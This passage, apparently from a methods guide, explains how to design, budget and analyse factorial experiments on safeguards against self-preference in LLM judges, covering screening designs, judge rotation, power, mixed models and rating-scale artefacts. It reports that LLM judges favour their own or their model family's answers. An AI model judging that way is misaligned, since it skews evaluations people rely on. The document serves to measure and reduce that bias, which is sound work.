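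Strong overlap between safeguards can break the assumptions of screening. In an invented extreme case, inflation is 8 points with no safeguards, and any one of five safeguards removes it all. Of the 32 cells, only the one with no safeguards has any inflation. Every main effect is then 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 points in size, and so is every interaction, including the one among all five, so the effects are not sparse and the main effects are no larger than the interactions. A team that dropped every factor with an effect below 1 point would drop all five safeguards, and inflation would return to 8 points.

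Real safeguards are unlikely to substitute for each other this perfectly, but the sixteen-cell table shows a milder case, in which the interaction between rewriting and self-exclusion is as large as the main effect of judge instructions. Relying on heredity can also lead to mistakes when effects reverse. In the earlier reversal example, masking's main effect was only −0.5, so someone screening factors would probably discard masking even though it matters in both settings.

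### Fifteen prompt components, three at a time

Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, report a screening experiment on LLM prompts. They chose 15 short components, such as "Think through this step by step", and used exactly three in each prompt, on the grounds that models follow long lists of instructions badly. That left 455 possible prompts, and each design tested 21 of them. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K with every prompt, for a total of 4,200 calls per design.

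The three-component limit rules out ordinary fractional factorial designs, which need some prompts with many components turned on. Xie and colleagues used a computer search to find 21 prompts in which every component, and every pair of components, appeared about equally often. They first ran a one-at-a-time pilot of 16 × 50 = 800 calls to roughly estimate the effect sizes, then used simulations based on the pilot to tune the search. Ablation can help design a larger experiment like this even if its estimates are too rough to decide which components to keep.

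The same two components came out as harmful in all three tuned designs: setting up equations before computing, and organising the information in a table or list. Step-by-step thinking and solving each part separately came out as helpful in two of the designs. Xie and colleagues then tested the results on new problems, comparing an empty prompt, which scored about 83%, with each design's three best and three worst components.

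The designs identified harmful components more reliably than helpful ones. For eight of the nine designs compared, the three components picked as worst lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 percentage points. The best result from components picked as helpful was a gain of 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, and most designs' picks gave no meaningful gain or lowered accuracy.

Xie and colleagues attribute this to the high starting score, which left little room for improvement. The design may also have contributed. Every prompt has three components, so adding one means leaving another out. The estimates therefore compare components with one another and not with an empty prompt, and the three "best" components may only be the least harmful.

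The experiment also provides almost no information about interactions. Each prompt contains three pairs of components, so the 21 prompts can include at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs.

The test on new problems also does not show that careful design beat chance. A design of randomly chosen prompts gained 1.1 points from its best three components and lost 6.7 from its worst three, which is about as good as the tuned designs. Xie and colleagues consider this luck, because the random design used components unevenly and its least precise estimate had 2.9 times the standard error of its most precise. Uneven use is a real risk, but the tuned design that fitted the screening data best was also the only one of the nine designs whose predictions of harm failed.

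The method could suit a team that has many candidate sentences for the judge's instructions but room for only a few. However, the experiment measured accuracy on mathematics and did not involve a judge or self-preference. Masking and self-exclusion don't take up space in the prompt, so the team doesn't need to limit them in this way.

### Drawing combinations at random

A team can also choose the combinations at random, switching each factor on or off with a coin toss. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, study this approach for biology, where each cell on a plate may receive a random mix of treatments. They prove that a probability of one half for every factor is close to optimal for estimating all the effects together, whatever order of interaction the analyst includes. They compare different probabilities, so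 their proof doesn't show that coin tosses beat a well-chosen fixed fraction of the combinations.

With only a few combinations, a fixed fraction is usually better than choosing settings at random. If coin tosses set each factor in n cells, the columns for two factors typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 0.29 for 12 cells. This correlation is nearly as strong as the one-third leakage in the Plackett-Burman design, and it affects main effects as well as interactions.

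Random combinations are a good option when each question can have its own. With 620 questions, the size of Ansari and colleagues' medical set, the typical correlation between two factors' settings is only 0.04. That many random combinations would generally be enough to estimate all 67 coefficients in a statistical model with an overall mean, eleven main effects and 55 two-factor interactions, though perhaps not precisely. However, software must then build a different pipeline for each question, and faults will be harder to spot.

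Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used random subsets on a much larger scale to study the internal components of image classifiers. In each of 50,000 runs, they disabled a random 10% of one network's 2,306 components. They then fitted a regression that added up the components' effects. It predicted the results of disabling new subsets better than scores from disabling one component at a time did. They chose the subsets at random for simplicity and suggest that more careful choices might need fewer runs.

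Disabling 10% of components instead of half also changes what the regression estimates, because each component's effect is estimated with most of the others on. A team with a nearly settled pipeline could likewise keep each safeguard on 90% of the time, so that the estimates describe changes to a pipeline close to its own. The variance of each main effect would rise from 4s²/N to s²/(0.9 × 0.1 × N) = 11.1s²/N, so the team would need almost three times as many calls for the same precision.

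### Screen, drop, then cross the survivors

Experimenters with a long list usually screen every factor, drop the ones that don't seem to matter, and run a full factorial on the rest. With the invented numbers, a team might screen eleven factors in 12 cells and add the 12 mirrored cells to remove most of the false effects. It would then keep the four safeguards and cross them in 16 more cells, for a total of 40 cells instead of the 2,048 needed for a full factorial on all eleven factors. Experimenters commonly advise using no more than a quarter of the budget on the first screen, in case the team finds that it chose the wrong settings or left out an important factor.

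The team should fix each dropped factor at the setting it intends to use, since the second experiment's results apply only to those settings. It should also check that it hasn't dropped a group of substitutes, by running one extra cell with all the dropped safeguards on and another with all of them off. In the five-safeguard example, inflation would rise from zero in the first cell to 8 points in the second.

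Chang and Li describe a drug-development study that screened eight factors in a 12-run Plackett-Burman design, making each formulation three times. The researchers then tested all eight combinations of three of those factors in a full factorial experiment. Two of the three significantly affected particle size and the share of the drug that the particles captured.

The researchers left the type of stabiliser out of the second experiment even though it had affected three of the four outcomes in the screen, so they didn't choose the three factors by counting significant results. They probably left it out because they could fix it at the better option. A team could treat self-exclusion the same way. If the screen shows a reduction of about 6 points and the team is certain to use self-exclusion, the next experiment can keep it on and cross only masking, rewriting and judge instructions, which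 takes eight cells instead of sixteen.

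## Setting the budget of cells, items and judge calls

An experiment on safeguards has three main costs:

total cost = (cells × set-up cost) + (rewritten answers × cost of a rewrite) + (judge calls × cost of a call)

Setting up a cell means building its prompts and testing a few questions to check that the right labels and texts appear. In *Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables*, Collins, Dziak and Li (2009) similarly distinguish the cost of each experimental condition from the cost of each subject.

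For a fixed number of judge calls, running fewer cells saves only set-up work. Each main effect compares half the calls with the other half, whether the team spreads them over sixteen cells or eight, so a half fraction estimates main effects no more precisely than the full design. If the team drops eight cells and their calls, the variance of each main-effect estimate doubles. Fractions make sense when cells take a lot of work to set up, or when the team wants to add factors without adding cells.

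The amount of set-up work determined the design of ENACT, a British experiment on the reports that tell hospitals and general practices how well they meet clinical standards. In *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features*, Wright-Hughes, Willis and colleagues (2022) tested six changes to these reports, such as adding a graph or a patient's story. Running all 64 combinations for five national audits would have meant building and checking 320 versions. They ran 32 combinations, which cut the number to 160, but they still needed about 500 participants. Half the combinations are enough to estimate the two-factor interactions separately from one another when there are six factors, but not when there are four.

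In many LLM pipelines, adding a cell takes little work once the software has a switch for each safeguard, and most of the money goes on judge calls.

### Two cells from one set of verdicts

Masking, rewriting and judge instructions change what a judge reads, so each of their eight combinations needs its own set of calls. Self-exclusion only changes which verdicts count, so the team can calculate two cells from each set, one with every vote and one without self-votes. Eight sets of calls therefore fill all sixteen cells. Excluding a judge's votes on its whole model family works the same way and could be a third level of self-exclusion without more calls.

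The half fraction with X = MRJ needs the same eight sets, because each of its cells has a different combination of M, R and J. It uses only one of the two results from each set, so it aliases interactions without reducing the number of sets.

Reusing verdicts also makes the effect of self-exclusion more precise. Suppose models A, B, C and D judge one another's answers in pairs. In a contest between A and B, both A and B would be judging their own answers, so self-exclusion leaves only the verdicts of C and D. If each verdict has independent noise with variance t², the change in the average has variance

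Var[(C + D)/2 − (A + B + C + D)/4] = t²/4

Collecting new verdicts for the cell with self-exclusion would give t²/2 + t²/4 = 3t²/4, three times as much. When the verdicts are shared, though, the second cell adds no new evidence about masking, rewriting or instructions, and the analysis must not count those verdicts twice.

### Pricing an experiment

Suppose four models from different families answer 200 questions and judge one another's answers in pairs. The four answers to each question make six pairs, and each judge sees every pair in both orders. One set of calls is then

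200 questions × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,600 calls

and eight sets take 76,800. Each set is slightly larger than the entire experiment by Awuni and colleagues, who collected 9,312 verdicts with the same arrangement.

Rewriting takes only 200 × 4 = 800 requests, because the team saves each rewritten answer and reuses it at all four settings with rewriting on. If each judging or rewriting request cost one cent, judging would cost $768 and rewriting $8. Rewriting therefore adds little to the cost of this experiment, though it may be expensive in a live pipeline.

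The team also needs reference scores for the original and the rewritten answers. An outside judge that compares every pair in both orders makes 2,400 calls for each version, or 4,800 in total. Checking accuracy at every setting with 100 pairs of clearly unequal answers adds 100 × 2 × 4 × 8 = 6,400 calls and 200 rewrites. These numbers are the same whether or not self-votes count.

There are several ways to reduce the 76,800 main calls.

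| Plan | Judge calls | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every question at all eight settings | 76,800 | Nothing |
| Half fraction, skipping the self-votes it would discard | 57,600 | Separate estimates of two-factor interactions |
| Self-exclusion always on | 38,400 | The effect of self-exclusion and its interactions |
| Only the three pairs containing one chosen model | 38,400 | The inflation of the other models |
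| Each question at four of the eight settings | 38,400 | A clean three-way interaction of M, R and J, and direct comparisons on the same questions |

Two of the four judges in every contest have their own answer in it, so self-votes make up half of each set. Testing self-exclusion therefore adds no judge calls only if the team would collect self-votes anyway. A team that will definitely exclude them can skip 4,800 calls per set. The half fraction can skip them only in its four cells with self-exclusion on, which saves 4 × 4,800 = 19,200 calls. If each judge ranks all four answers in a single call, the team can't skip the self-votes separately, and the half fraction saves no calls.

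If outside judges replace the excluded ones, two replacements for each pair add 4,800 calls per set, so all sixteen cells take 76,800 + 8 × 4,800 = 115,200 calls. The half fraction needs four verdicts per pair and order in each of its eight cells, or 76,800 calls, which is a third fewer. The replacements are part of the pipeline, so they can't also provide the reference scores.

### Giving each question half the settings

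The team can halve the calls and still run every setting by dividing the questions at random into two groups of 100, then judging one group at four settings and the other at the remaining four. The inflation figures below come from the invented sixteen-cell table, with self-votes counted.

| Group 1: safeguards on | Inflation | Group 2: safeguards on | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 9 | None | 12 |
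| R | 8 | M, R | 7 |
| J | 11 | M, J | 8 |
| M, R, J | 6 | R, J | 7 |

Each safeguard is on at two of the four settings in each group, so every question contributes to all three main effects. The number of calls falls to 100 × 4 × 48 × 2 = 38,400, where 48 is the number of verdicts on one question at one setting. The team still has to rewrite all 800 answers, because both groups include settings with rewriting on.

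Both groups are needed to estimate the effect of judge instructions correctly. In group 1, the instructions appear to do nothing, since inflation averages 8.5 points with or without them. In group 2, they appear to reduce inflation by 2 points. The estimates differ because the interaction between masking and rewriting is added to the effect of instructions in group 1 and subtracted from it in group 2. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct effect of −1 point, and half the difference between them gives the interaction of +1 point.

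If the questions in group 1 produced 2 points more inflation at every setting, these estimates would stay the same, because each comes from comparisons within a group. Only the three-way interaction of M, R and J would be wrong, because it compares the two groups' averages. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups, but they can still differ by chance.

Direct comparisons are affected more, because any two settings that differ by a single safeguard are in different groups. Comparing masking alone with the bare pipeline therefore also means comparing different questions. A team that mainly wants to know whether to add one safeguard should run both the bare pipeline and the pipeline with only that safeguard on every question.

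Wright-Hughes and colleagues used the same kind of split to keep their experiment balanced. They divided the 32 combinations into two blocks of 16, and each change to the report was applied in half of the combinations in each block. Each participant saw only one version because people remember what they have read. Nothing carries over between separate calls to an LLM judge, so one question can appear at several settings and its difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

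### More questions or more repeats

Extra calls can go towards new questions or towards repeated judgments of the old ones. Suppose the team judges Q questions at g settings, r times each. Let d² be the variance between questions in the true effect of masking, and e² the variance of one question's result at one setting due to judge noise. With all eight settings, the variance of masking's estimated effect is

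(d² + 4e²/(g × r)) / Q

Doubling the number of questions halves the variance from both question sampling and judge noise, while doubling the repeats per question uses the same number of calls but halves only the noise variance. Repeats help especially little at temperature 0, where a judge will mostly return the same verdict.

The same reasoning favours splitting the settings across questions over using fewer questions. Judging 100 questions at all eight settings takes 800 calls, as does judging 200 questions at four settings each. Noise contributes e²/200 to the variance of the estimated effect under both plans, but variation between questions contributes d²/100 with 100 questions and d²/200 with 200. The split plan adds some variation because each question's estimate of the masking effect also includes the interaction between rewriting and instructions. It is still better as long as that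 interaction varies less between questions than the masking effect does.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured how much questions contribute to the random variance of ordinary benchmark scores. They used five models as both candidates and judges on MT-Bench and on MindEval, which simulates mental health support sessions. They estimate that collecting the same number of answers from a fifth as many questions would multiply the variance of Qwen 2.5 7B's score on MT-Bench by 2.9. The same change would multiply the variance of Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on MindEval by only 1.3, because MindEval's scenarios are much more alike.

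These figures describe how much scores vary. The effects of safeguards could vary more or less than that, so a pilot should use the team's own questions. Judges can also behave differently across tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

Repeats are more worthwhile when questions are expensive. If a question costs c to prepare and v to judge once at every setting, the best number of repeats is

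r = √[(c/v) × (4e²/g)/d²]

In the priced example, judging one question at eight settings takes 384 calls and costs $3.84. If people provide the reference scores, they rate eight texts per question, four original and four rewritten. At the rates Yang and colleagues estimated, this costs $2.50 to $3.75 per answer, or $20 to $30 per question. If the two variance terms are equal, the formula gives about 2.3 to 2.8 repeats, so two or three would be reasonable. If outside LLM judges provide the reference scores, preparing a question costs much less and one judgment is usually enough.

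### Rotating the judges

A team can also save calls by using one judge per question instead of the whole panel. But judges differ in leniency, and adding questions doesn't average out a single judge's leniency. Zhu and colleagues therefore rotate the judges, so that each scores an equal share of the answers and their average differences from the panel cancel out.

One study compared four ways to spend five judge calls per question on MT-Bench and recorded how often each ranked a different model first than the full panel did.

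| Use of five calls per question | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 51% |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
| Judges take turns scoring five answers | 20% |

With 50 calls per question, rotation put the wrong model first in only 0.2% of trials, while a single judge still did so about half the time. On MindEval, every method that used several judges always put the right model first, so rotation had no advantage over the others.

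Rotating judges beats using all five on one answer because it samples five answers from the candidate model instead of one. That advantage disappears in an experiment that saves each answer and reuses it in every cell. Rotation can still help by letting the same number of calls cover more questions. With one judge per pair, 9,600 calls would cover 800 questions instead of 200, but the team would have to collect and rewrite four times as many answers.

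Rotating the judges doesn't remove self-preference, because it estimates the average score from the whole panel, including the self-vote. On MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.43 out of 5 across all five judges and 4.33 across the four judges other than itself. Rotation would estimate the 4.43, so the team would still need self-exclusion to remove the extra 0.10.

Zhu and colleagues' statistical model gives each judge one average offset for each candidate model, so other differences between judges go into the residual error. One is the interaction between question and judge, as when a judge is lenient on reasoning questions but strict on creative ones. Another is a judge's reaction to a particular answer, such as a dislike of one that rambles. Rotation averages these interactions down as the number of calls grows, but it doesn't cancel them.

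This matters for safeguards because a judge may favour its own answers more on some questions than on others. The team should keep the same judge on each pair at every setting, so that a comparison between settings doesn't also change the judge. It should also expect a less precise estimate for self-exclusion, because when a pair has only one judge, excluding a self-vote leaves that pair with no verdict. The cells with and without self-exclusion then no longer cover the same pairs, whereas with all four judges on every pair, they compare different judges' verdicts on the same texts.

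Zhu and colleagues treat every call as equally expensive. If one judge costs ten times as much as another, an equal rotation is no longer the cheapest way to reach a given precision.

### Power for main effects

Power is the chance that an experiment will produce a statistically significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. At the usual 5% significance level, 80% power requires an effect 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 to reach significance plus 0.84 for the power), and 90% power requires 3.24.

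With N independent results of standard deviation s, a main effect has a standard error of 2s/√N. To detect an effect of size δ with 80% power therefore takes

N = 4 × (2.8 × s/δ)²

ENACT aimed to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations with 90% power. At that power, the multiplier is 3.24 instead of 2.8, which gives 4 × (3.24/0.3)² ≈ 467 people, close to the target of 500. The trial used the same participants to test all six factors.

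Judge calls aren't independent in this way, since many of them concern the same question. Awuni and colleagues calculated the interval for their overall result by resampling whole prompts, which treats the 48 verdicts on a prompt as one block. The team should do the same in its power calculation. It can calculate the effect of masking separately for each question, find the standard deviation D of those estimates in a pilot, and use

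Q = (2.8 × D/δ)²

The table assumes an invented D of 15 points for every effect listed, with each question judged once at each of the eight settings. The effect sizes come from the invented sixteen-cell table.

| Effect | Size, points | Power with 200 questions | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 2 | 47% | 441 |
| Masking | 1.5 | 29% | 784 |
| Judge instructions | 1 | 16% | 1,764 |
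| Masking × rewriting | 0.5 | 8% | 7,056 |

With 200 questions, the standard error is 15/√200 = 1.06 points, so an experiment with 76,800 calls has 80% power only for effects of about 3 points or more. It would therefore probably miss three of the four safeguards. The invented D of 15 points is plausible, since Awuni and colleagues report an interval of 5.0 to 10.2 points for Qwen's lift from 194 prompts, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per prompt. However, their experiment measured favouritism, not the effect of a safeguard.

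Splitting the settings saves less than half the calls if the team keeps power fixed, because it then needs more questions. Suppose judge noise accounts for half of D² when each question runs at eight settings. Running each question at four settings doubles the noise term and raises D² by half, so masking needs 1,176 questions instead of 784. The total falls from 784 × 384 = 301,056 calls to 1,176 × 192 = 225,792, a saving of a quarter.

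### When an interaction needs 16 times the sample

The popular rule that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample needed for a main effect comes from a statistics blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). The post assumes that interactions are half the size of main effects. The estimate of the interaction also has twice the standard error, as a 2023 post with the same title explains. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is therefore a quarter of that for the main effect, and making up for this takes 4² = 16 times the data. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect would have about 11% power for the interaction.

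This appears to contradict Walwyn and colleagues' claim that main effects and interactions are equally precise, but the two use different definitions of an interaction. The blog posts define it as the full difference between two conditional effects. Yates's definition, used here, halves both the estimate and its standard error. The choice of definition doesn't affect the power to detect a given pattern in the data, but it changes what "half as large" means.

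The invented patterns below all have a main effect of −2 for masking.

| Masking without rewriting | Masking with rewriting | Full difference | Interaction (half the difference) | Sample relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 × |
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 4 × |
| −2.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 16 × |

An interaction half the size of the main effect therefore needs 4 times the sample under Yates's definition and 16 times under the full-difference definition. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* uses the full difference and gives sample sizes in the same proportions. With a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, interactions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 need 664, 2,656 and 10,624 participants respectively.

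The comparison also depends on which earlier experiment a team has in mind. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, starts from an experiment with two cells and 100 people that found an effect. Testing whether a second factor reduces that effect by 70% takes four cells and 800 people for the same power. In the second row of the table, rewriting reduces the effect of masking by two thirds, from 3 points to 1. A team that had tested masking on a bare pipeline would need nine times as many calls as in that test to detect this interaction with the same power.

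The 16-fold rule is probably too pessimistic for safeguards that remove the same bias, since one may cancel most of another's effect. It is a reasonable warning about safeguards that act at different stages and overlap only slightly. The team should decide in advance which interaction would change its choice of pipeline, and calculate the sample needed to estimate that one. If that sample is 7,056 questions, directly comparing the two pipelines under consideration may be better.

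Interactions with self-exclusion are an exception, because the cells with and without self-exclusion use the same verdicts. With four judges on every pair and independent noise, each set of verdicts contributes the average of its two cells' results to the interaction between masking and rewriting, with variance 5t²/16. It contributes half the difference between those results to the interaction between rewriting and self-exclusion, with variance t²/16. If judge noise is the main source of error, the interaction between rewriting and self-exclusion needs only a fifth as many calls as the one between masking and rewriting for the same size of effect.

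Even a well-planned experiment may reveal little about interactions, as ENACT shows. Wright-Hughes and colleagues allowed recruitment to continue up to 1,200 people to improve the power to detect interactions. After recruitment opened, they discovered repeat entries, linked to one general practice, that had been made to collect £25 vouchers. They paused the experiment to tighten its security. They randomised 1,241 entries over both phases of recruitment but excluded all 603 from the five days affected. That left 638 people, of whom 566 finished the questionnaire.

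None of the six changes had a clear effect of its own on people's intention to follow the clinical standard, measured on a scale from −3 to +3. The clearest interaction was between adding graphs and adding optional detail, which worked against each other (regression coefficient −0.112, standard error 0.056, p = 0.047). The p-values for the main effects of several other changes imply the same standard error, as Yates's definition predicts. But if the true interaction were as large as the estimate, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time.

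## Analysing the results and catching false interactions

A team should look at the cell means first, then estimate each effect with an interval based on questions instead of calls, and then fit a statistical model. Some false interactions are visible in the cell means, but those that come from the rating scale, or from cells that cover different questions or judges, need separate checks.

### Cell means

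For each cell, the team should list the inflation, the accuracy on clearly unequal pairs, the share of calls that returned no usable verdict, and how often each judge gave each score. It should then read all the cells together, because a subset can mislead. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed judges an irrelevant earlier score for the same answer, always below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. They also tested a warning to disregard it. These are GPT-4.1's mean scores for one summary:

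| | No earlier score | Earlier score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

The warning made GPT-4.1 score more generously, but it didn't make it less influenced by the earlier score. It raised the score by 0.226 when an earlier score was shown and by 0.255 when there was none to disregard. Someone who looked only at the middle column, which gives the difference between the two "earlier score shown" cells, would wrongly conclude that the warning had undone about half the harm.

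The same warning did help on a second task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning but did not lower it when the warning was included (95% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects, 1.8 to 13.7 points). So an instruction can interact with a bias on one task and not on another.

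### Intervals from questions, not calls

The simplest analysis is to calculate masking's effect separately for each question, using that question's cells, and average the results. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question estimates divided by the square root of the number of questions.

Repeated calls on one question aren't independent evidence because they share whatever is peculiar to that question. For example, if an answer contains an obvious stylistic clue, masking will have little effect on any of the calls. If m calls on a question have pairwise correlation ρ, they are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent calls. With ρ = 0.5, 100 calls are equivalent to about two.

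Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid verdicts on only 20 texts, and they calculated their intervals by treating the texts, rather than the verdicts, as independent. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the earlier score lowered ratings by 0.71 points (interval 0.25 to 1.14). Based on their published figures, treating the 16,000 calls behind this comparison as independent would have given an interval of about 0.66 to 0.76, which is nine times too narrow.

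They used a bootstrap, which also suits an experiment on safeguards. The software draws whole questions at random with replacement, recalculates every effect, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each effect form its interval. Each draw includes all of a question's cells, so the method correctly handles the verdicts that the cells with and without self-exclusion share. A team that tested half the settings on one group of questions and half on another should draw within each group.

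More repeats don't make a judge's scores accurate, either. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays at least three times each. One or two calls per essay were enough for a reproducible score, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

### A mixed model with questions and judges

A mixed model estimates the average effects together with how much they vary between questions and judges. Let y be the named model's inflation according to judge j on question q, and let m, r and i be +1 or −1 for masking, rewriting and judge instructions on or off. The model is

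y = μ + β_M m + β_R r + β_I i + β_MR mr + β_MI mi + β_RI ri + β_MRI mri

  + (u_q + u_Mq m + u_Rq r + u_Iq i)

  + (v_j + v_Mj m + v_Rj r + v_Ij i) + e

The first line contains the average effects, and doubling a β gives the effect defined earlier. The u terms vary by question, with u_q allowing some questions to have more inflation than others and u_Mq allowing masking to work better on some questions. The v terms do the same for judges, and e is the remaining noise.

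Analysts often include only u_q and v_j, which assumes that a safeguard has the same effect on every question and every judge. Suppose a team judges 200 questions ten times at each of the eight settings. Suppose also that each safeguard's true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that judge noise has a standard deviation of 15 points. The true standard error of masking's effect is then 0.75 points, but a model without the u_Mq, u_Rq and u_Iq terms would give about 0.27.

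Leaving out variation between judges can distort the results just as much. Chae and colleagues estimated a self-preference of 0.18 points across all ten judges, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.23. When they let the effect vary between judges, it was no longer significant, and its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63, depending on the rating criterion. With ten judges, that much variation gives a standard error of at least 0.13, five times what the first interval implies.

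Four judges are too few to estimate such variation well. A team that will always use the same four should give each judge its own fixed coefficients, though the conclusions will then apply only to those judges. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this for their eight judges.

The equation leaves out self-exclusion because including it would mean entering the shared verdicts twice. Instead, for each question and setting, the team can subtract the inflation with all votes from the inflation without self-votes. In the invented sixteen-cell table, this change is −8 with neither masking nor rewriting, −6 with masking alone, −5 with rewriting alone and −5 with both. The average, −6, is the main effect of self-exclusion. The average change is −6.5 without masking and −5.5 with it, and half the difference is the MX interaction, +0.5.

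The team should also report each judge's results separately. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, the average shift was about −0.25 points, but it ranged from −0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to −0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. The team should compare small differences between judges with how much a single judge's scores vary on a retest. In *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM*, Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland found that models checking other models' work favoured their own family. After they adjusted for strictness, the favouritism was smaller than the variation in the checkers' own scores on a retest, clearly so for three of the five families.

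### When each cell has one number

Sometimes the analyst has only a published table with one result per cell. With sixteen cells, estimating all fifteen effects leaves no data for estimating noise.

In Cuthbert Daniel's half-normal plot, from 1959, the analyst sorts the effects by absolute size and plots them against the sizes expected from fifteen draws of pure noise. Effects that are only noise fall roughly on a straight line through the origin, and large real effects lie well above it.

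Russell Lenth turned this idea into a calculation in 1989. To apply it to the invented table, suppose the team collected separate verdicts for every cell and noise shifted each of the fifteen effects, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The estimates, ignoring signs, might be 6.6 (X), 1.9 (M), 1.5 (R), 1.2 (RX), 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 (J), 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

1. Multiply the median by 1.5, which gives 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. (The median size of pure noise is about two thirds of its standard deviation.)
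2. Set aside any effect larger than 2.5 times this figure, here 2.6. Only self-exclusion goes.
3. Multiply the median of the rest by 1.5. It is again 0.7, so the estimated standard error is 1.05.
4. Multiply by 2.57, the value for fifteen effects, to get a margin of 2.7 points.

Only self-exclusion exceeds the margin. On the plot, masking and rewriting would also lie close to the line. With the true standard error of 0.5, the margin would be 0.98, and masking, rewriting and RX would also exceed it. Lenth's method overestimates the noise here because it assumes that most effects are zero, but eight of these fifteen are real.

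The method also assumes that every effect is equally precise, which is false when cells with and without self-exclusion share verdicts. A team with its own question-level data doesn't need it. It is more useful for checking someone else's claims about a single-run table, provided the reader doesn't treat an effect's failure to pass as evidence that the effect is absent.

### Interactions made by the scale

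Suppose a judge picks its own answer 90% of the time, and masking and rewriting each lower the log-odds of that choice by one. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, and each safeguard divides them by about 2.72.

| Invented own-win rate | Rewriting off | Rewriting on |
|---|---|---|
| Masking off | 90.0% | 76.8% |
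| Masking on | 76.8% | 54.9% |

The safeguards act independently in log-odds, but they appear to reinforce each other when measured in percentage points. Masking removes 13.2 points alone and 21.9 when added to rewriting. The difference between the two effects is −8.7 points, or −4.3 after halving by Yates's convention.

If the same judge started at 54.9%, the same safeguards would take it to 30.9% and then 14.2%. The first would remove 24.0 points and the second 16.8, so they would appear to overlap. A team could therefore find reinforcement with a biased judge and overlap with a fairer one, even though the safeguards work the same way in both cases.

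*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) gives a real example of checking several scales. One model's accuracy was 62% against another's 17% on an easy benchmark, but only 66% against 57% on real data. The first model's advantage was clearly larger on the benchmark whether measured in percentage points, in log-odds, or as a share of remaining errors. But the size of the difference depended on the scale. About 80% of the benchmark advantage failed to carry over to real data on the first two scales, and about 60% on the third.

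Economists have the same problem with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another and so gives the interaction before halving. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, review its use on outcomes with limits, such as yes-or-no answers, and recommend logit models (which work in log-odds) or Poisson models, depending on the outcome. For LLM judges, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a log-odds model in which each change to the prompt has a shift shared by all judges and a further shift for each judge. The team could also use log-odds when fitting the mixed model above to individual wins and losses.

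Log-odds aren't always the right scale, though. If a leaderboard publishes win rates, its readers will see the effect of dropping a safeguard in percentage points, so an interaction in points matters when deciding whether to drop one. But it isn't evidence that two safeguards remove the same clue. A team that wants to explain how safeguards work should look for an interaction that appears on both scales. A reversal, where masking helps without rewriting but harms with it, will always appear on both, because no scale that preserves the order of the results can remove it.

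### Floors, ceilings and rounding

Ratings add another difficulty. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models a judge as forming a continuous impression of an answer and then reporting the rating band it falls into. The bands may not be equally wide, and the top band has no upper limit.

In an invented example, a judge scores answers from 1 to 5. Its impression of its own answer corresponds to a 6, and masking and rewriting would each lower that by 1 point.

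| | Neither | Masking | Rewriting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Recorded score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In some cases, each safeguard appears effective only in combination. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that judges' scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale and tie frequently, so such cases could be common.

Rounding can also create false interactions in the middle of the scale. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, built 150 sets of questionnaire answers without interactions and tested 738 pairs of identities in each. When the answers were continuous, their method flagged an average of 0.09 false interactions per set. After they rounded the answers to the questionnaire's scale, it flagged at least one false interaction in 20% of sets, although they had designed it to do so in 5%. Other published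 methods did so in at least 73%.

A floor can even reverse a main effect. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, compared risky conversations with control conversations. One judge often gave the lowest score, 0, and a second rarely did. The control average was 0.29 with the first judge and 1.21 with the second. For the two Claude models, which had the lowest control scores, the second judge rated the risky conversations better than the controls on all three dimensions. The judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so comparing their rankings would not have revealed the reversal.

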